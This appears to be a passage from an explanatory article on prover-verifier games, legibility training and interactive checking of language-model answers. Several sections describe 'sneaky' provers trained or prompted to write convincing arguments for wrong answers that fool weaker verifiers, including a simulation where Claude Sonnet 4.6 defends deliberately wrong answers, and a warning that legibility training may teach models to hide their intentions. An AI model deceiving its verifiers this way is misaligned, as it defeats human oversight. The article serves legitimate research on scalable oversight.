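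### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues did test people. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements. Nobody told the contractors whether they had judged correctly, and none worked for more than four hours. The researchers dropped four contractors whose results they couldn't distinguish from guessing.

The contractors struggled most with a prover trained only to reach the right answer, becoming slower and less accurate as its training went on. It began to solve each problem in several ways within one text, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. With the helpful prover from the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the last round they judged its solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which had learned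 from human-written mathematics. So the game kept solutions about as legible as they were at the start while the prover's accuracy rose.

The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's mistakes. People saw the sneaky prover's work only in an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution. They spotted a comparatively high share of the flaws, but fewer in later rounds. All ten worked through the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, or practice could have hidden part of it. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. The study is therefore decent evidence that people can check a helpful prover's solutions, but weak evidence about whether they can check a sneaky prover's.

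### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only on correct answers, at about 60% versus 80% according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*.

Some users would gladly accept lower accuracy in exchange for answers they can check. On 1,000 problems, the legible prover gets about 600 right and the other gets about 800 right. If a user could recognise every wrong answer from the legible prover and none from the other, she would have about 600 answers she could rely on instead of 1,000 with about 200 unidentified errors. No verifier in the study was that good, and a calculator would serve her as well for grade-school arithmetic.

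The size of the tax may also depend on how the researchers trained the prover. The reward favoured convincing solutions over correct ones. One set of weights had to play both roles, which may be why the helpful role's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. The prover also used the same text to work out the answer and to justify it, which Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge may have made the tax look larger than necessary. They suggest that one model could solve the problem in any way that works, and a second could rewrite the solution for a reader.

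Their experiment used one set of fairly easy problems and models now several generations old, but it is still the largest test of legibility training with people among the studies discussed here. Later work has taken up the suggested division of labour, used a person as the verifier, and applied Merlin and Morgana to documents.

### Does a checkable model have to be right?

Kim and Lee object to the definition of completeness as well as the tax. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover complete if, on every problem, its solution is correct *and* the verifier accepts it. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the solution whenever it is correct. They call the correctness requirement unnatural because a model may get some problems wrong and still give correct, checkable proofs on others.

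In an invented example, a model solves 600 of 1,000 problems, and the verifier accepts 570 of the 600 correct solutions and 40 of the 400 wrong ones.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct and accepted, out of all problems (Kirchner and colleagues) | 57% |
| Accepted, out of correct solutions (Kim and Lee) | 95% |
| Correct, out of accepted solutions | 93% |

A developer can't tell from the first figure whether to improve the model's mathematics or its writing, while the second shows that the writing is fine. Kim and Lee are right about this. But completeness as they define it is useful only alongside the model's accuracy, because a model that never gets anything right satisfies it automatically. A user deciding whether to rely on an accepted answer needs the third figure, which depends on accuracy, completeness and soundness.

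The two definitions also differ on soundness. Kim and Lee require the verifier to reject every possible text with a wrong answer. Kirchner and colleagues require this only for texts from provers of the same model family as the helpful prover, because the user intends to trust answers from those models. This narrower requirement is easier to test, but it must be retested whenever the user switches to a new model.

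In both papers, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct, so the verifier learns to accept faulty arguments that happen to end in the right number. Kirchner and colleagues asked their contractors to judge the solution, not only its answer, which gave them a stricter task than the verifier that was supposed to resemble them. The verifier also reads the whole problem, whereas Arthur sees only the certificate. A verifier that could do the arithmetic itself could therefore ignore the prover's argument and still be complete and sound.

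### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee split the prover into a *solver* and a *translator*. The solver learns only to reach correct answers. The translator receives the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrites the solution so that a smaller verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it learns the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and must produce a convincing argument for a wrong one.

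They prove that the verifier-first version of this game has the desired equilibria, in which the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts exactly the correct solutions among those it might receive. Their experiment used Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) as solver and translator, and Qwen2 (1.5 billion) as verifier, on similar grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
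| Llama-2 before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the older method | 22.3% |

The design almost guarantees that the tax will seem to vanish, because the translator receives the answer and only has to repeat it. It did so on 99.8% of the test problems.

The verifier may still reject a correct answer if the translator can't make the solver's reasoning clear. Such rejections would lower completeness but not accuracy, so accuracy figures aren't enough to compare the systems. A more useful measure is how many correct answers the verifier accepts from each system at the same rate of false acceptance. Kim and Lee found that the sneaky translator needed more training steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier was improving, but two rounds with small models are limited evidence.

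The figure of 22.3% probably exaggerates the tax. Kim and Lee concede that the prover in their version of the older method could not reason before writing its proof, and that this could be a main cause of its poor result. The solver, by contrast, could write up to 2,048 tokens before the translator started. Kim and Lee also observe that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they ran no tests with people to see whether this helps them find mistakes.

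### Readable reasoning and real reasoning

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than it does for Jacovi and Goldberg. The translator is faithful if its answer matches the solver's, even if its argument is unrelated to how the solver reached that answer. The difference hardly matters for the paint problem, where anyone can check the division, but it would matter to the refused loan applicant.

The solver's own text isn't necessarily a reliable record either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites research in which a model's step-by-step reasoning left out factors that had biased its answer. Kirchner and colleagues warn that their own method could limit a model's performance and encourage it to hide its intentions, because it trains the model's reasoning to look good. This risk is a better argument for a translator than the accuracy figures are. With a translator, a developer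 can train only the version meant for readers and leave the solver's reasoning alone, as long as nobody mistakes that version for the reasoning itself.

### Questioning a language model

A person who can't follow a long argument may still be able to check parts of it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes how she could do this and what she would be entitled to conclude. The model first gives a claim and an outline of its argument. She may then question a premise, ask for the support behind an inference, propose a counterexample, or ask for a test she can run. The claim and any records it refers to must stay the same during the review. If the model revises its answer, the review starts again.

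She also keeps a record, hidden from the model, of what she has checked, whether each check passed, and how much evidence has built up. Questions that only clarify may guide her next check, but they add no evidence.

The paper's running example is a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. Before the conversation begins, the organiser writes down every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel don't overlap. In each round she picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, a correct check exposes it with probability at least 1/J. The model can't lower this probability by arguing well, because the organiser can see from the records whether the times overlap.

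People make mistakes, so the calculation allows for them. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and c the lowest probability that she carries it out correctly. The probability that a false claim passes is then at most

1 − c(1 − q).

Her evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this number. She rejects the claim if a check fails or she runs out of rounds. She accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest risk she will take of accepting a false claim. The paper proves that her risk never exceeds δ, whatever the model outputs and however it adapts to her questions.

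The method works well for multiplying large tables of numbers. To check a claimed product C of two tables A and B, she picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than computing AB. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. If she carries out 99% of checks correctly, each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.98 (1/0.505). Five passes raise it from 1 to about 30, above the 20 she needs for a 5% risk.

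The schedule is a much less favourable case. With 100 requirements and 90% of checks carried out correctly, each passed check divides the evidence by 0.991, so she needs 332 of them. The paper notes that this is far beyond a budget of 20 rounds. Going through the whole list twice would be quicker. It would take 200 checks and miss a conflict at most 1% of the time, if she is just as reliable the second time. Random checks are worthwhile when each one has a good chance of exposing an error, as with the tables, or when a single error breaks many requirements.

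More checks also give her more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If the model answers adequately with probability a in each round, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim after n rounds is (ac)ⁿ. The paper compares five quick checks of a product with one full multiplication, given the same total effort:

| Review | Highest risk of accepting a false product | Lowest chance of accepting a true one |
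|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five quick checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the quick checks meet targets of at most 5% and at least 90%. But this comparison depends on assumed figures for how tiring each task is. If the full multiplication were half as tiring as the paper assumes, it would meet both targets and do better than the quick checks on true products.

A verifier can check a claim without access to the model's inner workings if four strict conditions hold. The claim must be definitely true or false, and each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim. The verifier must also carry out the checks reliably, even if the model words its replies to confuse her, and she must have time for enough of them. Nobody has yet measured whether people meet the reliability condition. An average error rate from a user study wouldn't be enough, because the proof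 needs a limit on errors that holds at every point in every conversation.

Many questions people ask language models also have no list of requirements to draw from. A person reviewing a legal argument can challenge one premise after another, and her challenges may be sensible, but she cannot use the theorem to calculate how likely they are to expose a mistake.

### When the evidence is a document

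Companies often have a language model answer questions from their own files, using passages that a search program retrieves. In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025) train such a model as Arthur, with two provers, Merlin and Morgana, who each hide part of the retrieved text. This restores the safeguard that free text lacks, because the provers can again only select from existing text.

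Parcalabescu, one of the researchers, gives an example in a company blog post of the same name. A buyer found a defect 15 working days ago and has now notified the supplier by signed letter. The contract allows 10, so the notice is late. Merlin leaves the deadline visible and hides the clauses around it. Morgana hides the deadline and leaves a clause that requires written notice. A careless model answers that the notice is valid because it was in writing, while Arthur should answer that the documents don't settle the question.

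A document of 40 sentences has more than a trillion possible selections of sentences, too many to test. So a program hides one sentence at a time and measures how far Arthur's probability of the correct answer falls. Merlin then hides the sentences that matter least, and Morgana hides those that matter most. Arthur trains on both versions and the original without knowing which he has. No one has to label questions as unanswerable.

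Deiseroth and colleagues tested models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on three sets of questions. On Morgana's versions of the questions, the training reduced wrong answers by 25 to 60 percentage points compared with the original models, and by 2 to 50 points compared with ordinary training on the same task. Accuracy was about the same as after ordinary training. This is useful for a company that would rather have no answer than an invented one.

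The mathematical guarantee is less secure. Deiseroth and colleagues calculate that when completeness and soundness are both 90%, the selected text supplies at least 0.28 of the 1 bit needed to settle whether an answer is correct. Their formula is Wäldchen and colleagues' bound with κ and α both set to 1. If κ were 5, the guaranteed minimum would fall below 0.01 bits. κ could be far larger than 5 because each document has so many possible selections, although it may not be.

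Parcalabescu's claim that imperfect choices by Merlin and Morgana only make the bound more cautious holds for Merlin, whose mistakes lower completeness, but not for Morgana. If she overlooks a misleading selection, soundness looks better than it is and the bound becomes too generous. Parcalabescu also reports that the program's choices agreed closely with an exhaustive search, which is better reassurance, at least for documents short enough to search.

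When Arthur is a language model, he may remember an answer from his original training. The preprint counts a correct answer to Morgana's version as sound, which measures whether Arthur avoids mistakes. The blog post counts only "the documents don't settle this", which measures whether he relies on the document, since a model that answers correctly without the deciding sentence must have got the answer from somewhere else. A company that wants answers from its own contracts needs the blog post's stricter rule, provided Morgana has removed every statement of the fact.

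Like Kim and Lee, Deiseroth and colleagues separate checkability from correctness. Their preferred score covers only questions that Arthur answers correctly from the original text. It can show that his correct answers depend on the document, but it gives no assurance about an answer that might be wrong, which is the kind a user most needs to check. Merlin and Morgana are also used only during training and testing, so the user receives an answer or a refusal without a certificate, though she can still look for the clause in the contract herself.

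### From a sneaky prover to a stronger one

Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier, but they kept the sneaky prover the same size as the helpful one and did not test a trained verifier against a larger prover. Their results therefore don't establish that a verifier will withstand sneaky provers larger than the one it was trained against. The smallest verifier's failure also suggests that the method can fail completely when the prover is too much larger than the verifier. Developers can then use a larger verifier, but they don't have that option when the verifier is a person.

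*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports simulations with newer models, in which a second language model replaced the person. This model asked its own questions and didn't follow the evidence rule, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of those answers. When Sonnet was also told that its verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

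Haiku accepted honest mistakes more often than deliberate ones. When Sonnet answered the same questions as well as it could, Haiku accepted 7 of its 47 wrong answers (15%) without change. The sample is small, and the questions that Sonnet gets wrong are probably hard for Haiku too. That shared difficulty is a reason not to treat a sneaky prover as the worst case. An honest prover makes its mistakes on the hardest questions, where a weak verifier is least able to help, while a sneaky prover gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly.

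The same pair did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test:

| Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted unchanged | Wrong answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, science questions | 67% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% |

On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Gemini accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, but 41% of the answers it accepted unchanged were still wrong. Neither verifier had been trained against a sneaky prover, which might have helped. Even so, a soundness figure measured on grade-school problems does not necessarily hold for harder ones, whether or not the prover is honest.

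The organiser's check of the schedule doesn't have this weakness. A stronger model can't change whether two sessions overlap, and it can't predict which requirement she will draw next. Her check relies on the list and the original records, so it protects her as long as she can compare two times correctly.
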